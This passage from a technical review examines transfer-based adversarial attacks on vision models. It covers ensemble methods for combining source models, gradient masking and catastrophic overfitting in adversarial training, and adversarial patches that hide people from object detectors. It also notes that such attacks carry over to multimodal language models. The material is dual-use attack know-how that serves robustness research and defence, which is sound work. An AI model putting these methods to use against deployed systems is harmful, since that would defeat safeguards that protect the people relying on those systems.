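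Normalising can also make the updates less steady. If the gradients from 16 models push a pixel up and those from 14 push it down with equal force, the average is small, and a slight change in the image can reverse its sign. The sign update still moves the pixel by a full step. Dong and colleagues normalise the gradients before adding them to the running total because their size varies from step to step, so a step on which the models' gradients mostly cancel counts as much as one on which they align. Conflict between models can thus produce the swings commonly attributed to training on one.

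Other studies agree that differences between models cause problems. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* attributes poor local optima to the variance of gradients between source models, which is zero by definition when there is only one source. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) similarly explains why ensembles transfer poorly between different architectures. Tao and colleagues' results also suggest that fooling several models at once is harder than fooling one. With a budget of 8/255, the plain iterated update fooled ResNet-34 on 99.6% of images when ResNet-34 was the only source. When they trained against three Inception networks together, it fooled them on 92%, 84% and 80% of images. The networks differ, so the number of models may not explain the whole gap.

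Conflict between models may matter more for camouflage, which can vary in fewer ways than a perturbation to every pixel of an image. In the camouflage study, Liu and colleagues note that different detectors may push the pattern in opposite directions on a car's door but in the same direction on its roof. They took an existing method that trains on several similar detectors and replaced these with very different ones. The resulting pattern transferred worse than one from a method that uses a single detector. The two methods also use different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of detectors, but it does show that extra models do not guarantee better transfer.

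*SEGA* (2025), which attacks models that rate image quality, takes the opposite view of averaging and combines the gradients of several source models to reduce the noise in any single one. The two views are compatible because they describe the same cancellation. Averaging removes parts of the gradient that help fool the model they came from but are noise for transfer. It works well as long as enough shared gradient remains. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that methods that adjust the models' weights according to their gradients reached high success rates, so attackers can manage the conflict.

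### Which senses of the claim stand

Results depend on which source model is chosen, and using more models reduces this dependence. Updates against a single frozen model swing, but the sign rule and the shape of the loss can cause this regardless of how many models are used. The swings also barely affect success on the source model. A perturbation generator could collapse, but there is no direct evidence of this. The moving-target problem does not apply to a frozen model.

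The fourth premise therefore holds only if "unstable" means that the result varies unpredictably with the choice of source model. The claim that the training process itself is unstable is unsupported, and gradient conflict is evidence against it. A direct test would train on one, two, four and more source models with the same images and optimiser, and record the cosine between successive updates and the spread of results across random starts.

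## Training a model on perturbations from a single source

In adversarial training, the model under attack learns from the perturbed images. This training can fail badly when all the perturbations come from the model being trained, and one remedy is to add perturbations from other models. The failure therefore seems to support the common claim, but it produces a weak defence rather than a weak perturbation.

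Let θ be the model's weights. Adversarial training tries to solve

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with gradient steps. The one-step update requires the least computation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) instead uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the budget and applies the iterated update. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, estimate that training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

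### How a model can weaken its own perturbations

With the one-step update, training minimises the average of

L(f_θ(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x), y))), y).

The weights θ appear twice in this loss, once in the model that classifies the perturbed image and once in the gradient that creates the perturbation. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the model resist strong perturbations or by changing the gradient so that the perturbations become weak.

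Suppose that the loss depends on a single pixel. It is 0 when the pixel is darkened by the full budget of 0.1, 1 at the original value and 2 when brightened by 0.1. The one-step update brightens the pixel, and the loss is 2. Now suppose that training reverses the slope of the loss, but only within 0.01 of the original value. The update now darkens the pixel, and the loss is 0. The training loss has fallen from 2 to 0, but brightening the pixel by 0.1 still gives a loss of 2.

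This is gradient masking, in which effective perturbations still exist within the budget but the model's gradient no longer leads to them. A perturbation from another model can expose it, because that model's gradient does not have the same kink and may point toward brightening. A small random first step can also expose it. Moving the pixel by 0.05 in either direction takes it off the kink, to where the gradient points toward brightening. A second step of 0.05 then gives a loss of 2 if the first step brightened the pixel, or returns the loss to 1 if the first step darkened it.

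In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues found this failure by comparing an ordinary Inception v3 with one trained partly on its own one-step perturbations. They used ImageNet and a perturbation budget of 16. Both models misclassified 22.0% of unperturbed images. The table shows their error rates under attack.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Trained on its own one-step perturbations |
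|---|---|---|
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Strongest attack transferred from other models | 51.2% | 40.8% |

The strongest transferred attack caused more errors on the adversarially trained model than an attack using the model's own gradient, while the ordinary model showed the reverse. The first row alone therefore gives the misleading impression that adversarial training almost removed the problem. The random first step raised the error rate by 10 points on the ordinary model and by 38 points on the trained one, where it also worked better than a first step along the gradient.

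Simply adding a random step to the training does not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with randomised one-step perturbations. It correctly classified more than 90% of images with such perturbations, but only 18% under a 20-step PGD attack.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already reported a related effect called label leaking. A model trained on one-step perturbations classified 76.6% of ordinary images correctly but 86% to 89% of perturbed ones, so the perturbations must have helped it. The attack uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and the resulting pattern can reveal that label. With perturbations made without the correct label, accuracy on perturbed images was 72% to 73%, below the 77.3% on ordinary images. The one-step attacks in the table above also avoid the leak, because they aim at the label that the model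 considers least likely.

### Taking perturbations from fixed models

Ensemble adversarial training removes most of the model's influence over the perturbations. For each batch of images, Tramèr and colleagues randomly chose the current model or one of several models they had already trained to generate the perturbations. The other models' weights stayed fixed, so the current model could not weaken their perturbations by changing the shape of its own loss surface. It could lower its loss on those images only by classifying them better.

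Adding perturbations from two outside models to training lowered the error rate under the strongest transferred attack from 40.8% to 34.0%. The attack turned about 14% of the model's otherwise correct answers into errors, compared with 24% when the model trained only on its own perturbations and 37% without adversarial training. Adding a third outside model lowered the error rate only slightly further, to 33.4%. It also raised the error rate under the model's own one-step perturbations from 30.0% to 43.3%, because fewer of the training images contained those perturbations.

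Tramèr and colleagues conclude that separating the source of the perturbations from the model being trained helps more than increasing the variety of perturbations. Their experiments on handwritten digits mostly support this. For one convolutional network, a single outside model with the same architecture cut the highest error on transferred perturbations from 10.8% to 6.6%, and three outside models cut it to 6.5%. A fully connected network was an exception. Its error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one outside model but fell to 29.8% with three.

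The ImageNet test was fairly easy in one respect, because the attacks came from Inception v4 and two ResNets, all closely related to models used to generate the training perturbations. Still, an Inception-ResNet trained this way came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition for defences.

### Stronger attacks on the remedy

The defence did not work against multi-step attacks that used the model's own gradients. Kannan and colleagues report 1.3% accuracy under such attacks, hardly better than the 0.7% of an ordinary model.

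Its accuracy under transferred attacks also fell, from 66.6% to 47.1%, when Kannan and colleagues ran an iterated attack from a source they had trained on multi-step perturbations. They suspect this attack transferred well because of how they trained the source. They also presented the source as a strong defence, with 27.9% accuracy under attacks that used its gradients. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) lowered that figure to 0.1% with a better attack, so a model can be a useful source of transferred attacks even if it is not a good defence.

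Dong and colleagues attacked three networks trained with ensemble adversarial training. Momentum attacks made using one ordinary source model fooled them on 8% to 26% of images, and attacks that combined six source models fooled them on 23% to 40%. However, the six always included the other two ensemble-trained networks, whose similarity to the target may explain part of the gain.

Later attacks fooled defended networks using only undefended sources. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) combined four ordinary networks with methods that alter the image at each step. The attack succeeded on more than 98.6% of images on average over seven models, which were the four sources and the same three ensemble-trained networks. Even if it fooled the sources every time, it must have averaged at least 96.7% on the defended networks. Ensemble adversarial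 training had made these networks resistant to the transferred attacks of 2017, but not to transferred attacks in general.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also seem to work for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then collapse, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises rapidly. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack declines gradually.

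Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one-step perturbations. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training perturbations no longer pointed towards the model's real weaknesses. Gradient masking made the model look more robust than before under an attack with only three small steps, where its accuracy was 86%.

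Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. According to Pan, the weights drift in a direction in which the training loss is almost flat, so the gradient does not push them back.

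This suggests a remedy that takes little compute: resetting the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. Pan combined this with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it. This is weak evidence, because three of the four runs with the reset enabled never triggered it. A comparison using the same random seed is more convincing, since a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.6% under a strong set of attacks, whereas a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later and gave 7.9%. The remedy fails for plain one-step training, because the average eventually drifts too.

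Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule in a model that responds to a trigger pattern. They propose that one-step perturbations come to contain a faint pattern for each class, which the model processes through a separate pathway. One of their collapsed models correctly classified 80.8% of ordinary images, 76.6% of one-step perturbed images and 0.0% of PGD-perturbed images. When they added a term to the training objective based on the distance between each perturbation and the average perturbation for its class, the collapse did not occur, and accuracy on PGD-perturbed images ended at 34.0%. This supports the idea that class patterns contribute to the collapse. Label leaking is also consistent with this idea.

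Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, point to a mismatch between the gradient and the budget. The one-step update moves every pixel by the same amount, even if only a few pixels matter. For a gradient g with d entries, the cosine between the gradient and the update is

√(PR/d), where PR = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)².

PR is roughly the number of gradient entries that matter. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if the gradient is spread evenly over just 30 of them, the cosine is only about 0.10. Almost all of the perturbation then goes into values where the gradient is close to zero.

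Mehouachi and Jabari found that training stayed stable when they limited the perturbation's overall length instead of the change to each pixel. But their length limit of 32/255 was much stricter than their per-pixel limit of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a perturbation about 14 times as long as the length limit allows. The smaller perturbations may therefore explain much of the stability, regardless of how the gradient is distributed.

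### One model or one weak step

Multi-step training helps tell the two possible causes apart because it still generates every perturbation from the model being trained. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports the same network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each kind of training.

| Images tested | Trained on one-step perturbations | Trained on PGD perturbations |
|---|---|---|
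| Ordinary | 87.4% | 79.4% |
| One-step | 90.9% | 51.7% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 43.7% |

Both networks trained only on perturbations from themselves, but one-step training failed completely and PGD training did not, so using a single model is not enough to cause the failure. PGD starts at a random point and recomputes the gradient at each step, so a small kink in the loss around the original image cannot prevent it from finding effective perturbations. The network would have to distort the loss along PGD's whole path.

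Training with single-step perturbations does not always collapse. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The best multi-step method reached 50.5% but took more than twice as long to train. The successful one-step methods still use only the model's own gradients, but they choose better starting points for the perturbation or penalise abrupt changes in the model's output.

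Other one-step methods remained unreliable. One averaged 32% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs. The plain one-step method scored a steady 37%, but it may still have collapsed. Pan and Yao tested the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which can come from before a collapse. When Pan repeated plain one-step training under the same protocol, it collapsed in all three runs, around epoch 20.

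Stability may also depend on how many of the model's weights training can change. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on one-step perturbations collapsed at a budget of 8. A pretrained transformer stayed stable at budgets below 16 when training adjusted only small added modules, and below 24 when it adjusted only the bias terms. Freezing most of the weights may have limited how curved the model's loss could become. But the architectures also differ, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

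Multi-step adversarial training can fail when too little of the model is trainable. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) froze a transformer and trained only the classifier on top of it. Training on PGD perturbations made against the current classifier worked for small perturbation budgets but failed for larger ones. The perturbations moved images of different classes into a region of the transformer's output space where the classifier could not separate them.

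They then trained on PGD perturbations from one fixed copy of the system. Accuracy on perturbations from a larger transformer rose from 7.7% to 66%, so a single fixed source can be enough to improve resistance to transferred attacks. But these perturbations were not made against the retrained classifier. Using a fixed source made training easier but did not remove the weakness that had made the other method fail.

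Gradient masking in one-step training therefore requires that the perturbations depend on the weights being trained and that the step be weak enough for a small change in the loss to misdirect it. Using fixed outside models removes the first condition, and using stronger steps removes the second. Ensemble adversarial training still left ImageNet models with 1.3% accuracy under multi-step attacks that used their own gradients, whereas PGD training gave the CIFAR-10 network more than 40%. However, the datasets and budgets differ, and PGD training reached only 3.9% in Kannan and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. The CIFAR-10 comparison is the clearest because it changes only the attack used in training, and it indicates that the weak step is mostly responsible.

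### Repeated rounds of patches and retraining

Developers can also alternate between training the attack and training the defence. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, trained a patch to hide people from the detector YOLOv10, retrained the detector with the patch in its training images, then trained a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeated this for several rounds. The detector's weights stay fixed while a patch trains, and the patches stay fixed while the detector trains, so the detector cannot weaken its training patches as it learns.

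They used either one or three new patches per round, and retrained on either the latest patches alone or all the patches so far. For testing, they trained separate patches in the same way and measured how far these lowered the detector's average precision from the 0.52 it scored with plain grey patches.

When training included only the latest patch, test patches lowered the score by a further 0.10 on average. Training on three patches per round gave better protection, but each detector resisted patches from its own round better than the next detector did, which suggests that retraining on new patches erased some of the earlier protection. Bayer and colleagues attribute this to too little variety among the patches. When they included all the earlier patches in training, later detectors kept their resistance to those patches.

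The choice of patches for retraining also affected how well the resulting patches transferred to 21 ordinary YOLO detectors. When retraining used only the latest patches, second-round patches were more effective than first-round ones, but patches from later rounds tended to become weaker. When retraining also included earlier patches, later patches tended to become stronger, though unevenly. Every patch was trained against one detector at a time, so the difference came from how that detector had been retrained.

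No setting fully protected the detectors against new patches. Each patch took about three and a half hours to train, which limited the number of rounds. It is unclear whether more rounds would lead to a stable balance.

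## Training against several models at once

The fifth premise of the common claim is that adding source models fixes both poor transfer and unstable training. A perturbation is optimised against a single loss, so an attacker using several source models (an ensemble) has to combine their outputs. How the attacker combines them determines which models the optimisation focuses on most.

### Three ways to combine source models

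A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. Attackers can average over the models at any of these three stages. For K models, let zₖ be the logits of model k and pₖ the probability that it gives to the correct label. The combined loss is then one of the following:

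- Averaged probabilities: −log[(p₁ + … + p_K)/K]
- Averaged logits: −log of the correct label's probability after applying softmax to (z₁ + … + z_K)/K
- Averaged losses: −(log p₁ + … + log p_K)/K

Suppose two models classify a picture of a cat as either "cat" or "dog". A model's margin is its cat logit minus its dog logit. The perturbation has already fooled model A, which has a margin of −4 and gives "cat" a probability of 2%. Model B still has a margin of +2 and gives "cat" a probability of 88%. Each weight in the table is the rate at which the combined loss rises as that model's margin falls.

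| Quantity averaged | Combined loss | Weight on A (fooled) | Weight on B (not fooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Logits | 1.31 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Losses | 2.07 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

Averaging losses puts eight times as much weight on A as on B, although A already gives the wrong answer. Averaging probabilities puts six times as much weight on B, but only because B's confidence is moderate. If B's margin were 10, a small change would barely affect its probability, and A would get almost 400 times as much weight as B.

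Averaging logits always weights both margins equally, but it can lead an attacker to stop too early. The average margin here is −1, so the combined model already answers "dog" while B still answers "cat". *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* reports that logits work better than the other two choices, and later studies of classifiers mostly use them. Encoders need a different choice because their output vectors can have different lengths, so Huang and colleagues averaged the losses of their CLIP encoders in the X-Transfer study.

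### One source model compared with four

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran the momentum method for ten steps with a budget of 16/255, first against ResNet-50 alone and then against ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together. The table covers the nine models that they did not train against in either run. The last four rows are systems that clean the image or add random noise before classifying it.

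| Model tested | One source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 14.5% | 32.2% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 52.6% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 65.3% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.6% | 43.4% |
| HGD (learned denoiser) | 17.9% | 63.0% |
| RS (random noise) | 27.4% | 31.4% |
| NRP (learned purifier) | 58.5% | 93.8% |
| DiffPure (cleaning by a diffusion model) | 13.3% | 20.6% |

Average success on these nine models rose from 28% to 52%. The benchmark's own averages, 38.3% and 66.8%, slightly overstate the gain because they include the source models, and the second run has three more of these than the first.

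All four sources are convolutional networks, yet success on the four transformers more than doubled, from 23% to 54%. The perturbations still fooled every source on at least 99.4% of images. In the linear example, adding sources weakened the effect on each one, but at this budget the perturbation was evidently stronger than it needed to be to fool them.

The adversarially trained network's error rate hardly changed, and the attack probably didn't cause most of its errors. The four-source run also computed four times as many gradients, but the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the SVRE paper (named after its method, described below) found that running plain averaging for more steps lowered success on unseen models.

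### When an added source does harm

*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) tested different mixtures of convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-10, using the iterated update with a budget of 8/255. With plain averaging, the attacks had these average success rates on unseen models:

| Source models | On convolutional networks | On transformers |
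|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional | 50.9% | 10.8% |
| The same three and a transformer | 57.3% | 22.5% |
| Three transformers | 36.7% | 69.8% |
| The same three and a ResNet-18 | 43.8% | 54.5% |

Adding a transformer to the convolutional networks improved transfer to both families. Adding a ResNet-18 to the transformers improved transfer to convolutional networks by 7 points but reduced transfer to transformers by 15. An extra source can therefore make a perturbation less effective on the models the attacker cares about. Gradient conflict is a likely reason, since the ResNet's gradient makes up a quarter of the average and differs most from the others.

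The harm may depend on the setting. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* also mixed the two families, on ImageNet, and reports no such effect.

### Variance reduction

Researchers have proposed several ways to handle disagreement between source models. SVRE, short for stochastic variance reduced ensemble, borrows from a method for training networks on randomly drawn examples. At the current image x, it computes each model's gradient gₖ(x) and their average ḡ(x). It then takes a series of trial steps, 16 if there are four models. For each trial step it picks one model at random and follows

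gₖ(x′) − gₖ(x) + ḡ(x),

where x′ is the trial image so far. The directions accumulated over the trial steps determine one real step from x, and SVRE discards the trial image.

At the first trial step x′ equals x, so the formula gives the average gradient whichever model is picked. Later steps add to that average the change in the chosen model's gradient between x and x′. If every loss were linear, the gradients would never change, and SVRE would do the same as plain averaging. Any advantage must therefore come from the curvature of the losses, which the trial steps sample before the real step.

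The term "variance reduction" is slightly misleading here. In ordinary training, the technique reduces the noise that comes from using one random example at a time. Plain averaging uses all the source models at every step, so it doesn't have this noise.

The SVRE paper tested the method on four ImageNet networks, training on three and testing on the fourth. With momentum, average success was 84.1% for plain averaging and 93.6% for SVRE. SVRE uses nine times as many gradients, 36 per step instead of four, but plain averaging still had lower success when given the same number.

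### Adaptive weights

Chen, Yin and colleagues instead change how much each model counts. Their method, AdaEA, takes a trial step along each model's gradient and checks how well that step works on the other models. For model i, let rᵢ be the average loss that its step causes on the others, as a share of the loss that each would suffer from a step along its own gradient. The models' weights are then proportional to

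exp(β · rᵢ), with β = 10.

With this β, small differences in r produce large differences in weight. If three models have r values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their weights are 87%, 12% and 2%, so the first model nearly determines the step.

AdaEA also filters the gradient pixel by pixel. It treats the gradient's three colour values at each pixel as a vector and calculates the average cosine between the models' vectors. If the average is −0.3 or lower, the models' gradients conflict strongly at that pixel, and the method leaves the pixel unchanged for that step.

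On CIFAR-10, plain averaging succeeded on 27% of images. The weights alone raised this to 40%, the filter alone to 42% and both together to 45%. With AdaEA, adding the ResNet-18 to three transformer sources no longer reduced success on transformers (72.7% before, 72.8% after), and it raised success on convolutional networks from 37% to 50%.

### Flat regions close to every model's optimum

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, look for what they call a common weakness of the source models. Their loss measures the attack's failure, so lower is better. Let pᵢ be the local optimum of model i that lies closest to the perturbed image x, and let Hᵢ be the curvature of the loss there. To second order, the average loss is

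average of [Lᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)].

There is no first-order term because the slope at an optimum is zero. Citing earlier work, they assume that all local optima are about equally good, which leaves only the second term to improve. If curvature and distance are uncorrelated, that term is at most

½ · (average ‖Hᵢ‖) · (average ‖x − pᵢ‖²).

The attacker can therefore lower the loss by finding a flatter region or one where the models' optima are closer together. For example, if two models' losses have curvature 1 and depend on a single pixel, with optima at changes of 2 and 6, the best compromise is a change of 4, where each loss is ½ · 2² = 2 above its minimum. With a curvature of ¼, each loss would be 0.5 above its minimum. If the curvature were still 1 but the optima were at 9 and 10, each loss would be 0.125 above its minimum.

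An attacker does not know the optima, but the gradients give an indication of how far away they are. Near an optimum, the distance x − pᵢ is about Hᵢ⁻¹gᵢ, so a small gradient means that the optimum is close. At a point where the models' average gradient is zero,

‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_N‖² = −2 · (sum of gᵢ · gⱼ over all pairs of models).

Making the gradients oppose one another less therefore also makes them smaller, which brings x closer to every model's optimum.

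The algorithm, called the common weakness attack or CWA, begins each round with a small step that makes the attack worse. Measuring the next gradients from this worse point steers it away from narrow dips. It then takes a small step on each model in turn, starting each from where the last one ended, and finally moves the image in the direction of the total displacement. With two models and steps of size β, the total displacement, averaged over the two possible orders, is about

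−β(g₁ + g₂) + (β²/2) · ∇(g₁ · g₂).

The first part lowers both losses. The second part moves the perturbation towards points where the two models' gradients agree more. This requires no extra computation, because it results from computing the second model's gradient after the first model's step.

Like the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the theory of Chen, Zhang and colleagues does not cover optima on the edge of the budget. It also relies on the assumption that curvature and distance are uncorrelated.

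They trained against four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks, then tested on 31 other models and defences. Their method beat plain averaging by about 30 points against the strongest defences. Encouraging the gradients to agree helped most when the target resembled one of the source models. Under plain averaging, the other sources can outweigh the one that resembles the target.

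They also trained patches against YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 to hide people from object detectors. The table gives the average precision of the six detectors not used in training, so lower numbers mean a better patch.

| Training | Average precision on six unseen detectors |
|---|---|
| YOLOv3 alone | 55 |
| YOLOv5 alone | 41 |
| Both, plain averaging | 37 |
| Both, common weakness | 12 |

Adding a second detector improved on the better single-detector patch by only 4 points, while changing the algorithm added another 25. The new patch also worked better on each training detector than the patch trained on that detector alone, so the algorithm seems to find stronger patches in general. Training a patch on one detector with the same search for flat regions would show how much of the gain requires two detectors, but the paper does not report this test.

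### Keeping the disagreement

Tang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* that attacks should not suppress differences between the models' gradients, as SVRE and AdaEA do, because those differences help a perturbation transfer to other architectures. Their method, SMER, goes through the source models in random order and takes each trial step on one model alone. After each step, it uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weight given to each model to raise the whole ensemble's loss.

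SMER and CWA both step through the models one at a time, although the SMER paper presents this as preserving disagreement between the models and the CWA paper as encouraging agreement. The shared procedure may therefore matter more than either explanation.

### How the methods compare in other tests

All of these methods beat plain averaging in the papers that introduced them. The next table gives each method's difference from plain averaging, in percentage points, when every method uses momentum. The benchmark row covers the nine models that were not sources.

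| Test | SVRE | AdaEA | CWA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVRE paper | +9.5 | – | – | – |
| AdaEA paper, CIFAR-10 | −14.0 | +17.7 | – | – |
| SMER paper, three adversarially trained networks | +10.2 | −7.0 | – | +18.1 |
| *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* | +7.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +7.8 |
| 2026 benchmark | −0.8 | +0.4 | −9.0 | −0.5 |

SVRE and AdaEA each performed worse than plain averaging in a later paper that introduced a competing method. The SMER paper reports a gain for SVRE over plain averaging, but its figures for both methods match those in the original SVRE paper, so they are not independent support.

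Over all 13 models in the benchmark, plain averaging had a mean of 66.8%. Only AdaEA did better, with 67.1%, while SVRE had 66.2%, SMER 65.3% and CWA 59.7%. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite these four methods in concluding that methods which adjust the weights or regularise the gradients outperform plain averaging.

The test setups may explain some of the differences. Three of the four networks in the original SVRE test share Inception designs, whereas the benchmark's four sources have little in common. CWA works best when one source resembles the target, but the benchmark's sources include no transformer and no adversarially trained network. CWA also fooled ResNet-50, one of its own sources, on only 87% of images, so its settings may not have suited these models well.

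The best result in the same comparison, 74.1%, came from MBA, which samples many variants of a network with slightly different weights. It may have used variants of ResNet-50 alone, since a similar method, Ghost Networks, fooled Inception-v3 on only 52% of images, which is implausibly low if Inception-v3 was one of its sources. In the benchmark, sampling more models helped far more than any rule for combining four models.

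### How success grows with the number of models

In their scaling-law study, Liu and colleagues collected 64 public classifiers and drew random sets of between one and 64 as sources. They tested on seven other classifiers, with a budget of 8/255 and five chosen target labels. The success rate followed

success = α · log N + C,

where N is the number of source models. The slope α depended on the tested model's architecture, and C on the target label and other settings.

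Under this rule, every doubling of N adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose that an attack trained against one model succeeds on 10% of images and each doubling adds 12 points. With 64 models it would succeed on 82%, and with 128 on 94%. At 256 the formula gives 106%, so the rule must fail before then. It describes a middle range of N and can't be used to predict results for thousands of models.

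Adding more ordinary source models also helped against defended systems. Attack success rose by more than 20 points on adversarially trained networks, 30 on DiffPure and 70 on the HGD denoiser. Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, followed the same pattern, but with very different slopes.

The evidence has other limits. Each measurement used 100 images, so a success rate of 50% for one label has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Most tests were targeted. For the untargeted ones, Liu and colleagues cut the budget to 2/255 because success would otherwise have reached 100% too soon to show a trend. They used CWA with random changes to the image's frequencies, and the straight-line trend appeared only with algorithms like CWA and SVRE, which reduce gradient conflict.

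These results partly restore the case for CWA and SVRE. Their advantage over plain averaging may be small or absent with four source models but grow with larger ensembles, as expected if adding models worsens the conflict between them.

Adding models also changed the perturbations, which resembled noise with few models but began to show recognisable parts of the target object with many. This fits the idea that averaging across models removes patterns that only one model responds to.

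### Changing the source at every step

Using 64 models at every step takes a lot of computation and may not be necessary. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* separates the number of models used in each step from the number used over the whole run by picking a few models at random for each step. With momentum, ten steps and 20 available networks, average success on eight unseen models and defences was as follows:

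| Models per step | Choice of models | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | the same four throughout | 72.6% |
| 4 | a new random four each time | 88.4% |
| 20 | all | 93.2% |

Rotation achieved about three-quarters of the gain from using all 20 models while computing a fifth as many gradients. It beat SVRE and SMER, which reached about 80% with four fixed models but took 6 and 16 times as long, respectively. Across eight base methods, rotation improved success by an average of 8.5 points.

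In a smaller test on four defended systems, training against three fixed models reached 30.8%. Rotating three models chosen from four reached 35.1%, about the same as the 35.2% from using all four at once.

The paper attributes the gain to lower similarity between the gradients of successive steps, but this explains little. The cosine similarity was 0.0023 with three fixed models and 0.0022 with rotation among four, and both values are close to what unrelated gradients would give by chance. A simpler explanation is that the perturbation has to work on more models by the end of the run.

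Huang and colleagues extend rotation in X-Transfer, which trains a universal perturbation against a pool of encoders but uses only some of them at each step. The table shows average success on nine unseen encoders across eight image datasets.

| Encoders in the pool | Encoders per step | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% |

With the pool of 16, using just one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 together, and training took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. Each update used a single model, as in ordinary single-source training, but the model changed from step to step. The harm therefore comes from using the same model throughout training.

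If training needed several models at once to steady its updates, switching between single encoders should have failed, but X-Transfer's perturbation still transferred. This shows that a perturbation could transfer without averaging over models at every step, though not that the updates were smooth. X-Transfer also takes many steps, so it uses each encoder many times. Using one model per step may work less well in a ten-step attack.

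The gains from a larger pool slowed faster than the logarithmic rule predicts. Going from one encoder to 16 added about 5 points per doubling, the next doubling added 4, and the last added 2. The comparison isn't exact, because the number of encoders per step also changed. Success on three of the eight datasets was also already above 85% with 16 encoders, which left less room for improvement.

### Which models to choose

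X-Transfer does not pick encoders purely at random. It gives each encoder a score,

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a running average of how well encoder i has resisted the perturbation, nᵢ is how often the method has chosen it, and n is the total number of choices. It then uses the encoders with the highest scores. The first term favours those that the perturbation has not yet fooled, and the second makes sure that the method keeps trying neglected ones.

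This rule reached 69.2%, compared with 66.9% for random choice, so most of the gain over a single fixed encoder comes from rotation itself. For image classifiers, *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* found no benefit from guided selection. With two models per step, guided selection reached 83.0%, random choice 83.5%, and random choice without repeats 85.5%. Over ten steps, drawing without repeats uses all 20 models, while independent draws would use about 13 on average, so covering more models seems to matter more than guiding the selection.

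The same paper also compared mixed and single-family sets of four source models. Two of the eight models it tested were also sources in some sets, so they should be excluded from the comparison. On the other six, the mixed set averaged 72%, four DenseNets 70%, four DPNs 67%, four ResNets 66% and four VGGs 55%. Mixing families was clearly better than choosing a weak family but only slightly better than choosing the best one. Mixing still helps an attacker who does not know which family is best, because it avoids the worst choice.

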